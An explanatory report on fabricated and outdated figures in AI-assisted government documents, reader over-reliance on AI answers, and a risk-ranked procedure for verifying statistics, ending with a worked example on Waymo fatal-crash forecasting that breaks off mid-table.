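### A withdrawn policy and a blocked one

South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI because it contained false references. The government had published the draft on 10 April 2026, after the Cabinet approved it. The news site News24 then found that several of its academic sources were fictitious, as ITWeb (2026) reported. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, says that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious.

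The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation", according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), so he was inferring that AI had been used. He also said the failure had damaged the policy's credibility, which does not mean that its proposals were wrong.

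In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Recipients would have to teach "body literacy", meaning understanding how a healthy body works. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) identifies Kate Talmor as one of their lawyers. She looked up the seven articles that HHS had cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five seemed to be entirely made up, and the other three resembled articles in different journals.

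Judge Christopher Cooper quoted Talmor's findings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) and called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His attribution of them to AI is also an inference. HHS did not immediately respond when Education Week (2026) asked about the ruling.

Cooper stopped HHS from applying the new policy while the case continues, but he did not restore the grants that HHS had already cancelled. The false citations were only one of his many reasons. He also found that the conditions were probably too vague, contradicted the evidence and departed from earlier policy without explanation, so the policy might have failed in court even if all seven references had been correct.

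A fifth case is so far only an allegation. Moon (2026) reported in *A report on the benefits of AI* that an investigation had found numerous AI hallucinations in a paper by KPMG, another large consultancy.

### Why these cases can't give an error rate

An invented reference is easy to expose because anyone can search a catalogue for the title and journal or write to the named author. The people who caught these errors also had a reason to look, because Rudge knew the field and Talmor was trying to defeat the policy in court.

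A wrong statistic can go unnoticed because no author will complain about it and few readers have the data to check it. For example, a staffing plan might say that local recruitment saves 30% when the right figure is 20%, and the reference beside the number might still be genuine.

The public record could be distorted if some errors are discovered more often than others. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 policy reports contain an invented reference and 100 contain a wrong statistic from a model. If outsiders discover 20% of the invented references and 1% of the wrong statistics, the public hears about ten invented references and one wrong statistic. Invented references then seem ten times as common as wrong statistics, although they are half as common.

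The cases also can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many government reports had help from a language model. Authors often disclose it only after someone finds a mistake. South Africa's 10% is the rate for one reference list, which became famous because of its errors. The measured rates of invented links and unsupported claims are a better guide to how often models make these errors, though they don't show how many errors survive editing.

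### A correct figure that had gone out of date

The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), a draft memorandum for state legislators, has a subtler problem. It warns that general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58–82% of legal queries, and that specialised legal research tools from Westlaw did so more than 34% of the time and those from LexisNexis more than 17%.

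The source is a real Stanford University web page on the right subject, but it dates from 23 May 2024, and the memo gives that date only in a footnote. By the time the council presented the memo in August 2026, the figures were 27 months old. The range for general chatbots is older still, because it comes from an earlier study by the same group. In the 2026 test of Colombian law, the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. That test used different questions, so its results aren't directly comparable with Stanford's, but they are a good reason not to treat the old rates as current.

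The council noted that 51% of surveyed government employees used AI tools at least several times a week, and added that the number had probably risen since. It didn't add a similar caveat to the error rates, which are just as likely to have changed. The 51% also has a sourcing problem, because the memo attributes it to "a 2024 report" but the footnote leads to a summary from 2025.

### Why readers accept a supplied number

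Even a reader who distrusts a number may be influenced by it. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect called *anchoring*. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point difference between the two meaningless numbers.

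Anchoring affects professionals too. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 chose about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 chose about eight, so the difference in months was half the difference between the rolls. Anchoring has also replicated better than many famous findings in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated several anchoring experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found large effects.

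Suppose an analyst would have put a base rate at 10%, but a model supplies 30% first. If 36% of the gap carries over, the analyst will settle on about 17%, and may feel sceptical enough for having rejected the model's number. None of these experiments used AI, and a model's figure may influence people more than a random number from a wheel of fortune, because models are often right.

Readers may also stop working a problem out for themselves. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of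 those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those also trained in how to use it.

The consultants were capable and had the correct data in front of them. The result comes from a single task designed to expose this weakness, and it doesn't show that AI makes consultants worse in general. On tasks that suited GPT-4, they did better with it than without it. But an analyst often can't tell beforehand which kind of task a request for a statistic will be.

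A model's explanations don't reliably help readers notice wrong figures. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with a model's help. They relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

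Sources can help only if people use them, and outside the laboratory people rarely do. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits with a summary.

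By a rough calculation, readers would catch few errors this way. In Oumi's test, about 9% of Google's AI Overviews were wrong. At that rate, 90 of every 1,000 summaries in everyday searches would be wrong. If people were no more likely to click when an answer was wrong, they would open a source for about one of those 90. Everyday questions are probably easier than Oumi's, and a policy analyst presumably clicks more often than a casual searcher. Still, writers can't count on readers to notice when a linked source doesn't properly support a figure.

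Reviewers inside an organisation may also miss such errors. Deloitte told the finance department that its staff had checked the AI tools' output. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". South Africa's draft went through the Cabinet with its fictitious sources still in it. Each reader may assume that someone earlier has checked the references, especially when they look right. The false references in these cases often paired real researchers with believable titles in their fields.

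### How a number loses its origin

As a figure passes from one document to the next, each writer tends to drop some of the details that identify it. Deloitte's refund in Australia is an example that involves no AI. The refund was A$97,587, and the contract was worth A$440,000, or about US$290,000.

| Source | Wording | What the largest amount really is |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, September 2025 | "the final instalment totalling $97,587.11" | The refund |
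| Australian Greens, October 2025 | "just $97,587 (less than a quarter) of the $440,000 contract" | The contract price, correctly labelled |
| Accounting Times | "will partially refund the Australian government $440,000" | The contract price, worded like a refund |
| The Independent (Newfoundland and Labrador), November 2025 | "agreed to partially refund the government US$290,000" | The contract price in US dollars, worded like a refund |

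The outlets in the table did not necessarily copy one another, but anyone who took the last row literally would overstate the refund by a factor of 4.5. The overstated figure would be mismatched, with a genuine link to a newspaper that seems to support it.

Writers drop qualifications as easily as labels. Talmor wrote that five of HHS's seven articles "could not be found as cited", and three of those five seem to be garbled versions of real articles. Crosscheck first explains this correctly, but later in the same piece shortens it to "Five of them were not real." The piece also credits a quotation to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but the judge's opinion attributes it to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

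Three days after the South Dakota council presented its memo, Heidelberger (2026) quoted the memo's error rates in *LRC Warns Legislators*, a post on a political blog. The post links to the Stanford page but leaves out that the tests date from 2024. It also changes "more than" 34% and 17% to 34% and 17%, and uses results for legal questions to argue about AI in government generally.

A chatbot that searches for the error rates of legal AI tools could now find the blog post, the memo or the Stanford page. If it cites the post, a reader who checks the citation will find the rates there. A second chatbot might cite the memo and appear to confirm the first, although both answers would come from the same Stanford page from May 2024.

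## A procedure for checking figures before they are used

Readers and reviewers miss many wrong figures, so the analyst who asked for a figure has the best chance of catching an error in it. The table sets out a seven-step procedure.

| Step | Choice to make | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every figure the conclusion rests on | Mark each as recalled, retrieved, calculated, estimated or of unknown origin | The conclusion needs a number that isn't on the list |
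| 2. Rank the figures | Check now, check if time allows, or leave | Every figure has the same priority |
| 3. Trace each one to its primary source | Stop here, or follow the citation further | Two pages cite each other, or the number changes along the way |
| 4. Compare the source with the specification | Use the figure, replace it, or keep it as a stand-in | The table's notes leave part of the specification unanswered |
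| 5. Recompute derived figures outside the model | Accept or correct the result | The two results differ by more than rounding |
| 6. Record the figure and its status | Verified, corrected, stand-in or no source found | A colleague can't find the number from the record |
| 7. Decide what to do without a source | Drop the figure, use a wide range, or label it an estimate | The conclusion reads the same as if the figure were certain |

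In a made-up case, a town council has £750,000 for free holiday meals for children in poverty, and an analyst asks a chatbot what the scheme would cost. The chatbot supplies five figures: the town has 20,000 children, 21% of them are in poverty after housing costs, half of those eligible will take part, a similar scheme cost £300 a child last year, and prices have risen 4% since then. The total is 20,000 × 21% × 50% × £300 × 1.04 = £655,200, so the scheme seems to fit the budget.

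### Listing and ranking

The list should include numbers written as words, such as "half", and numbers that the calculation assumes without stating. Marking each number's origin takes care, because a phrase like "according to the agency's official notice" can be mistaken for a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, calls such wording a "verification signifier" because it suggests authority without showing the notice. If the answer has no link and no search log, the number's origin is unknown.

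A check is worth making when

chance the figure is wrong × chance that correcting it changes the decision × cost of a wrong decision > cost of checking

The second term is the chance that the decision would change if the figure is wrong. The easiest way to judge this is to work out how far the figure would have to move to change it. The council's estimate is £94,800 under budget, so any of the first three figures could be 14% higher before the money ran out. Suppose that running out halfway through the holidays would cost the council £60,000.

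| Figure | Chatbot's answer | Value that breaks the budget | Chance it is wrong | Chance a correction changes the decision | Expected saving | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in poverty | 21% | 24% | 40% | 50% | £12,000 | £20 |
| Children in the town | 20,000 | 22,900 | 20% | 5% | £600 | £10 |
| Take-up | 50% | 57% | 60% | 40% | £14,400 | £600 |
| Price rise | 4% | 19% | 70% | 0.01% | £4 | £10 |

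The price rise is the figure most likely to be wrong, but it is the only one not worth checking. Checking take-up has the largest expected saving, but it takes two days of phoning other councils. If time may run out, it makes sense to start with the checks that save the most per pound spent, which are the poverty rate and then the number of children.

The probabilities are guesses, but measured error rates for similar figures give a starting point. Rough guesses are usually good enough. The analyst's guess about take-up could be off by a factor of ten and the check would still be worth making.

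The rule tests each figure separately, so it can miss errors that matter only in combination. If the true number of children and the true take-up are both 10% higher than the figures used, the true cost is 21% higher than estimated and exceeds the budget, though neither error alone would push it over. The rule also leaves out embarrassment unless the analyst adds it to the cost of a wrong decision. In Australia, Deloitte had to repay A$97,587 even though it kept all its recommendations.

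British government analysts already work in a similar way. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the official guide to checking analysis, defines risk as the likelihood of an error combined with its effect. It tells analysts who are short of time to deal with the greatest risks first and to explain the remaining risks to whoever commissioned the work.

The ranking should change as results come in. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) studies the same problem in school admissions, where applicants claim priority for a place and the school has to decide whose claims to verify. The school needs to check a claim only if it could still change who gets in, and confirming one applicant's claim can make another's irrelevant. In the worst case, the school has to check every claim.

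### Tracing a figure to its source

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, has a good rule for how far back to trace a figure. Analysts must cite "the most original source" that has the information in a usable form. For a statistic, that is usually a table from the organisation that collected the data.

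1. Follow the model's link. If there isn't one, search for the number together with the name of the quantity and the likely agency.
2. On each page, find out whom the writer credits, and go there.
3. Stop at the organisation that counted or calculated the figure.
4. Open its table and read the row, the column heading, the unit and the notes.
5. Save a dated copy.

Any page in a chain of links can omit a detail that the next page includes. The South Dakota blog post, for example, left out that its error rates dated from 2024, but the Stanford page it linked to gave the date.

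Some figures can be traced only as far as a company that resells other people's data. ICS 206-01, a newer American intelligence standard, requires a citation of such data to give the original owner, where the data are held and any changes the reseller made, according to Pangea Research, which trains investigators. If the reseller won't disclose these details, the analyst hasn't reached the primary source and should record that.

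In the council's case, a half-hour check leads to the DWP's report on household incomes, which gives 21% as the rate before housing costs. Using the 27% rate after housing costs raises the estimate to £842,400, so the scheme that seemed to fit the budget would exceed it by £92,400.

The correction also means the analyst now needs to know whether take-up will stay below about 45%, rather than whether it will exceed 57%.

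### Comparing and recomputing

The 27% figure uses the right definition, but it covers the whole UK and the council needs a rate for one town. The AQuA Book calls such figures *surrogate data* and accepts them when nothing closer exists. The analyst should then record the decision to use the UK figure and test how much the conclusion depends on that choice. If the town's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 32%, the calculation should cover that range.

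Figures also go out of date. The AQuA Book suggests giving data a "sunset date", after which someone has to refresh or review them. For an annual series, the date of the next release is a natural choice.

The analyst recalculates derived figures in a spreadsheet or in code, using the checked inputs. Rounding explains small differences, and the analyst can calculate the range it allows. A published child poverty rate of 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, so among 20,000 children, between 5,300 and 5,500 are in poverty. A figure of 5,400 in the model's text is consistent with the published rate, but 5,700 means the model either made an arithmetic error or used another rate.

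### What to record

The American directive requires each citation to include the originator, title, date, page number if any, and an identifier precise enough to retrieve the source. Analysts also have to keep a copy of anything that might change or disappear, generally for at least a year. A policy analyst needs a few more fields. In this sample record, the 27% is real, but the chatbot's answer and the checking dates are invented.

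| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Used for | Number of children eligible for holiday meals |
| Supplied figure | 21%, "after housing costs", from a chatbot with search, 1 December 2026 |
| Checked value | 27% |
| Definition | Children in households below 60% of median income, after housing costs |
| Place and period | UK, year to March 2025 |
| Source | DWP, *Households Below Average Income*, release of March 2026; copy saved 2 December 2026 |
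| Status | Corrected from the source table; UK rate standing in for the town's |
| Checked by | A colleague who did not ask the chatbot |
| Review by | March 2027 |

The status field should record more than a tick. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sorts the claims in AI-written company memos into four groups. One memo's operating income of $4.5 billion was "verified" because it matched the company's filing. A count of 400.4 million customer transactions was "partially verified" because it did not exactly match the figure the researchers retrieved, but they found the mismatch too ambiguous to call the claim false. An average purchase of $89.11 was "unverified" because nothing in the source documents matched it. Opinions were "not applicable".

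Distinguishing "unverified" from "false" is useful because the $89.11 may well be correct. "Partially verified" is less helpful because a later reader can't tell which part is in doubt. A short note on what differs, such as "UK rate used in place of the town's", takes no longer to write.

People's accounts of their own checking are hard to rely on without a record. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented references in research papers, 86.7% of researchers said they verified their citations and 41.5% admitted to risky practices, so some researchers must have said both.

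### When there is no source

Suppose the analyst searches for an hour and can't find where the chatbot got its 50% take-up figure. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes an automated system that attaches a source location to every claim and rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. An analyst can also reject the figure if the conclusion stands without it, but the council can't estimate a cost without some assumption about take-up.

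Forecasters look for a *reference class*, a set of similar cases, and experienced forecasters try more than one because the choice can change the base rate considerably. The analyst might find that comparable councils had take-up between 40% and 60%, and that the town's own summer clubs drew 35% of eligible children. A model can suggest reference classes, but the analyst should ask it to list the individual cases and then count them, because a percentage alone can't be traced to the cases behind it.

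The range is now 35–60%, and the cost depends on both uncertain figures:

| Poverty rate in the town | 35% take-up | 45% take-up | 60% take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | £480,000 | £618,000 | £824,000 |
| 27% | £590,000 | £758,000 | £1,011,000 |
| 32% | £699,000 | £899,000 | £1,198,000 |

Four of the nine combinations fit the budget. The scheme may cost anything from about £0.5 million to £1.2 million, and this range is more useful than the single figure of £655,200. It suggests, for example, that the council could cap the scheme at 2,400 places, which would cost at most about £749,000 whatever the take-up. When a figure is doubtful, making a decision that doesn't depend on it is often better than spending another day looking for its source.

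### Auditing a long report

A deep research agent may deliver a report with 200 figures. Checking all of them at ten minutes each would take 33 hours. A reviewer can instead check every figure that the conclusion depends on, and then a random sample of the rest.

The analyst first needs a complete list of figures to sample from. A language model can compile one, but it will miss some figures. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for deep research reports, an automated process that went through reports sentence by sentence covered about 91% of the checkable claims. Searching the text for digits also helps, though it won't find "doubled" or "a third". The analyst should then choose the sample with a spreadsheet's random number function, because results from figures picked for looking odd don't represent the others.

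Suppose 30 sampled figures are all correct. If 10% of the report's figures were wrong, the chance of this would be 0.9³⁰, or 4%, so an error rate that high is unlikely. An error rate of 5% is quite possible, because the chance would then be 21%. For a sample with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, or 10% for 30 figures.

| Wrong figures found | Highest plausible error rate, 30 checked | Highest plausible error rate, 60 checked |
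|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 10.1% |

One error in a random sample of 30 suggests that about seven of the 200 figures are wrong, and the number could be close to 30, so correcting that one error is not enough. The analyst should find out what caused it and check every figure that could share the cause, such as those from the same table or those the model converted from another currency. If the error seems isolated, checking another 30 random figures will give a better estimate of how many are wrong. If the first 30 contain two errors, it is usually safer to check every figure that will stay in the report, or to cut the report down to what someone can check.

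Shortening the report is a serious option. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much a clean sample says about whether a document is entirely free of errors. If a document has *n* claims, of which *f* are false, the chance that *b* random checks miss all the false ones is

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If the reader thought beforehand that the document had a probability *p* of being free of errors, the probability after a clean sample is

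*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a document has no false claims, suspects that a bad document would have two, and checks a sample of five claims. If all five are correct, the reader's confidence rises to 82% for a document with 10 claims. For one with 80 claims, it rises only to 53%, so the five checks were of little use. To reach 80% confidence, the reader would have to check half the claims in either document, which means 5 in the shorter one and 40 in the longer one.

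Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations with claims from two fact-checking datasets. The results matched the formula, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulated checker never made a mistake and the content of the claims did not affect the simulation. Real checkers miss errors, so the true confidence would be lower. Errors in real reports also tend to share causes, which the formula ignores. Their rule for accepting a document is more widely useful. If the harm from accepting a bad document is nine times the benefit from accepting a good one, the reader needs to be at least 90% confident that the document is good before accepting it.

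Claims in a real document differ in importance, so random sampling can't replace ranking them. If the poverty rate were one of 200 figures, a random sample of 30 would have an 85% chance of leaving it out.

### What professional bodies require

Most official guidance on AI makes analysts responsible for checking without specifying how to do it. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation states in *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) that its Code of Practice applies to AI as it does to any other statistical method, and that it is updating its guidance on models accordingly. The code mainly covers people who produce official statistics, and the regulator found that they still use AI mostly for research, testing and administration. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub* makes government analysts responsible for validating what AI tools produce. The US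 state of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires a named reviewer to confirm that the output is correct and "something they are willing to stand behind".

GDS, the UK government's digital service, advises its staff to avoid AI for unfamiliar tasks because they may not be able to check the result. Following this advice would rule out many requests for statistics, since people often ask a model because they don't know the field. But comparing a figure with a table and its notes takes less expertise than producing the figure. The advice applies better to choosing among definitions, because an outsider may not realise there is a choice.

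The AQuA Book also requires someone other than the analyst to review every analysis, and it expects a log of data and assumptions. Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which accompanies a set of government quality logs, extends this to one-off requests, because ministers often base important decisions on them. The four figures in the council's estimate are one-off work of this kind.

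The intelligence agencies give the most specific guidance on citing AI. ODNI signed ICS 206-01 in December 2024, and Federal News Network reported that it covers the citation of generative AI. Pangea Research explains that analysts must describe the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge its contribution, because the model version and the wording of the prompt can change the output. This suits an AI-written summary, since the model is its source. But when an analyst uses a model to find a statistic, the source is the statistical agency's table. Citing "ChatGPT" for a poverty rate would meet a disclosure rule but wouldn't help the reader check the number.

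Fact-checkers use *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page and opening new tabs to see what others say about it. Mah's Stanford lesson plan, *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, teaches students to apply it to chatbots' answers. The technique replaces the usual advice to look out for anything suspicious. An opinion piece in Education Week (2024) criticised that advice, arguing that students know too little to tell what sounds "fishy". An analyst asking about an unfamiliar statistic has the same problem.

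Lateral reading is a good way to find out which organisation produces a statistic and whether experts trust it. It works less well for confirming a number, because ten web pages may all repeat the same outdated press release. Once the analyst has identified the right organisation, they should check the number in its table.

### Whether checking reduces errors

No experiment seems to have tested a procedure like this one on policy analysts, so the evidence covers only parts of it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which checking sources made people better at judging when they could rely on an AI's answer, though they still relied on some wrong answers. People who check sources may also be more careful in other ways, which could account for part of the difference.

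There is better evidence that people don't check systematically when left to themselves. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025. Only 14 said they always verified the answers, 39 said they never did, and the rest said they sometimes did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), several users described checking an answer only when it seemed strange.

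That instinct is a poor guide to errors that look plausible. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with a language model's help and could look things up. When they saw no indication of the model's uncertainty, the difference between how often they checked wrong answers and right ones was not statistically significant. An uncertainty rating for the whole answer helped, but people still reported searching the web for only 51% of wrong answers, compared with 40% of right ones. This supports ranking figures by their consequences, because an analyst can work out what depends on a figure even without being able to tell whether it is wrong.

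Review by a second person also has limits. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested how consistently people rate the quality of intelligence reports against the American standards, and concluded that reliable quality control takes at least three raters. Judging the quality of an argument is much harder than comparing a number with a table, so one checker is probably enough for most figures. Judgements such as whether a UK rate can be used for a particular town may need more than one.

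### The case against checking everything

Checking a model's figure can take longer than the time the model saved. If tracing a figure takes 20 minutes and finding it in the official table would have taken 15, the analyst has lost time by asking the model. An analyst who needs a single figure from a familiar source should therefore go straight to the table. The model is more useful when the analyst doesn't know which agency or table to look for, because the analyst would have to search for the primary source anyway.

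Checking figures can also create false confidence, because a document with 200 verified figures may still rest on a poor reference class or omit the one statistic that would change the conclusion. The AQuA Book distinguishes *verification*, checking that the analysis meets its specification, from *validation*, checking that it suits its purpose. An analyst who spends two days verifying background figures has less time to consider whether the council should cap the number of places instead of estimating take-up.

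Corrections can also introduce errors. A checker who doesn't know a figure's definition may replace a correct figure with an official one that measures something else. For example, they might change 27% back to 21% after finding 21% in a DWP table. Writing the definition next to each figure makes this less likely.

These are good reasons not to check everything, and the ranking rule already allows for them, since it leaves out the price rise and would leave out most figures in a long report. But they don't justify skipping the poverty rate, where a check costing £20 of an analyst's time was worth about £12,000. Sometimes there isn't time even for that check. The AQuA Book accepts that a decision may be too urgent for full checks, but it expects a written statement of the limitations if too little was checked as a result. The council would only need to write, "The poverty rate and take-up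 come from a chatbot, and nobody has checked them."

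## A worked example with mileage and crash rates

Suppose a forecaster has to answer this question: will a Waymo car with no human driver be involved in a fatal crash in the United States between 6 December 2026 and 5 December 2027? A crash counts if the Waymo car is hit or hits something, whoever is at fault, and anyone in the crash dies within 30 days. Here is an invented draft answer of the kind a language model might give:

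> Waymo's cars have driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The total is growing by about 40% a year, so they should drive about 51 million miles in the next twelve months. Human drivers have about 0.21 fatal crashes per million miles, and Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes than they do. That implies 0.53 fatal crashes, or a 41% chance of at least one.

The arithmetic is right, and so is the 95%, which comes from Waymo's data through June 2026. But the 127 million is more than a year old, the 0.21 includes crashes with serious injuries, and nothing shows where the 40% came from.

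### How far the fleet drives

Waymo updates its mileage every quarter. The June and December 2025 figures below come from EVMagz and Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*. The others come from Waymo's own releases.

| Through | Total driverless miles | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 31 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 44 million |
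| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 50 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 51 million |

The draft expects 51 million miles in a year, which is what Waymo drove in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

The total nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, but the quarterly figures have levelled off, so it would be a mistake to project that growth forward. The 50 million for early 2026 also seems to include all 5.4 million miles driven in Atlanta up to then, because Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in that release. Without Atlanta, the fleet drove about 44.5 million miles in the first quarter and 47.5 million in the second, a rise of 7%. If mileage kept rising by 7% a quarter, the cars in these five areas would drive about 270 million miles in the twelve months the question covers.

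The five areas, Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, account for all 271.3 million miles. But Waymo (2026) announced in October that anyone could now use its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and that it was expanding in Nashville and Orlando. Allowing for these cities, 300 million miles is a reasonable central estimate for the coming year. The total could be as low as 200 million if the fleet stays near the 4 million miles a week that EVwire reported in June, or as high as 450 million if Waymo expands quickly.

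About 22 weeks have passed since the end of June, so at the same weekly rate the fleet has probably driven about 360 million miles in all.

### From any crash to a fatal one

The draft's 0.21 covers serious injuries as well as deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a comparison for fatal crashes alone because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The forecaster therefore has to calculate the rate for human drivers from national data, and the result depends on how several terms are defined.

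NHTSA's rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles covers January to June 2026. Death rates are usually lower in the first half of the year. For example, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* shows the quarterly rate rising from 0.99 to 1.17 in 2014. Answering a twelve-month question requires a full-year rate, which NHTSA (2026) puts at 1.10 for 2025.

**Deaths or crashes.** One crash can kill several people, so there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths. If we assume a round figure of 1.1 deaths per fatal crash, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles correspond to 1.0 fatal crashes. Waymo blurred a similar distinction in its publicity in September, when it announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The 841 is its estimate of how many injury crashes it avoided, and Waymo explains in a footnote that it assumed at least one injured person per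 crash.

A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo illustrates the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own cars' crashes, so the fair comparison is with the second rate. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Assuming 1.5 vehicles per fatal crash, the human rate becomes 1.5 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one fourteenth of the draft's 0.21 per million.

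The national rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's human benchmarks cover only surface streets in the counties where it operates. Its benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so Waymo advises against using a national average. The benchmarks also change between releases. San Francisco's was 0.44 in the previous release, three months earlier. Waymo adjusts the benchmarks to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which probably explains some of the change.

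*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) suggests a fleet of roughly 4,000 cars. If those cars drove 4 million miles a week in total, each would drive about 52,000 miles a year, several times as far as most private cars. A crash rate per vehicle would therefore make robotaxis look much more dangerous than a rate per mile would.

A crash count may include every crash or only those reported to the police. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS results, started with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Excluding those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened under manual control, along with two that had missing descriptions, left 736. The researchers judged that a reasonable person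 might have reported 22% of these to the police. Only 64 of them involved driverless Waymo cars.

Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo raises its human benchmark to compensate. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's page puts the unreported share at 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same study for both. Neither figure matters for a forecast of fatal crashes, because the police hear about nearly all of them.

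### Involvement and fault

The draft quotes Waymo's 95% reduction correctly, but that figure covers all crashes with a serious injury or death, and the draft assumes it also applies to fatal crashes alone. The figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, whereas human drivers would be expected to have 58 over the same distance, so the true reduction could be below 90% even for serious crashes.

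A careful driver who avoids causing crashes can still be hit. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sorted crashes into eleven types, and Waymo now updates the breakdown with each release. Through June 2026, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. It had 59% fewer secondary crashes.

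Humanoid Liability, a website for lawyers and crash victims, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. The second known fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but the crash would count under the question's rules.

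Other crashes involving Waymos left people seriously injured. In Los Angeles in July 2026, a car seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and then hit a Waymo (The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In Phoenix on 16 November, a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection, and one person suffered life-threatening injuries (The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*). Even a perfect robotaxi could be involved in crashes like these, and the chance rises with every mile it drives.

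Judging fault would require different data, and insurance claims come closer to providing it. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. But injury claims are also far more common than deaths, so the 92%, like the 95%, doesn't establish the difference in death rates.

### How little a short record shows

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. This is weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers. At a rate of 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 0.75 over that distance and would have a 47% chance of having none.

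An upper bound shows how high the true crash rate could be. If a fleet has had no crashes, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the miles driven, just as it is about 3 divided by the number of figures checked when a sample from a long report contains no errors. If the fleet has had two crashes, the 3 becomes 6.3, because if 6.3 crashes were expected, there would be a 5% chance of two or fewer.

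| Record | Best estimate, per 100 million miles | Upper bound, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal crashes in 50 million miles | 0 | 6.0 |
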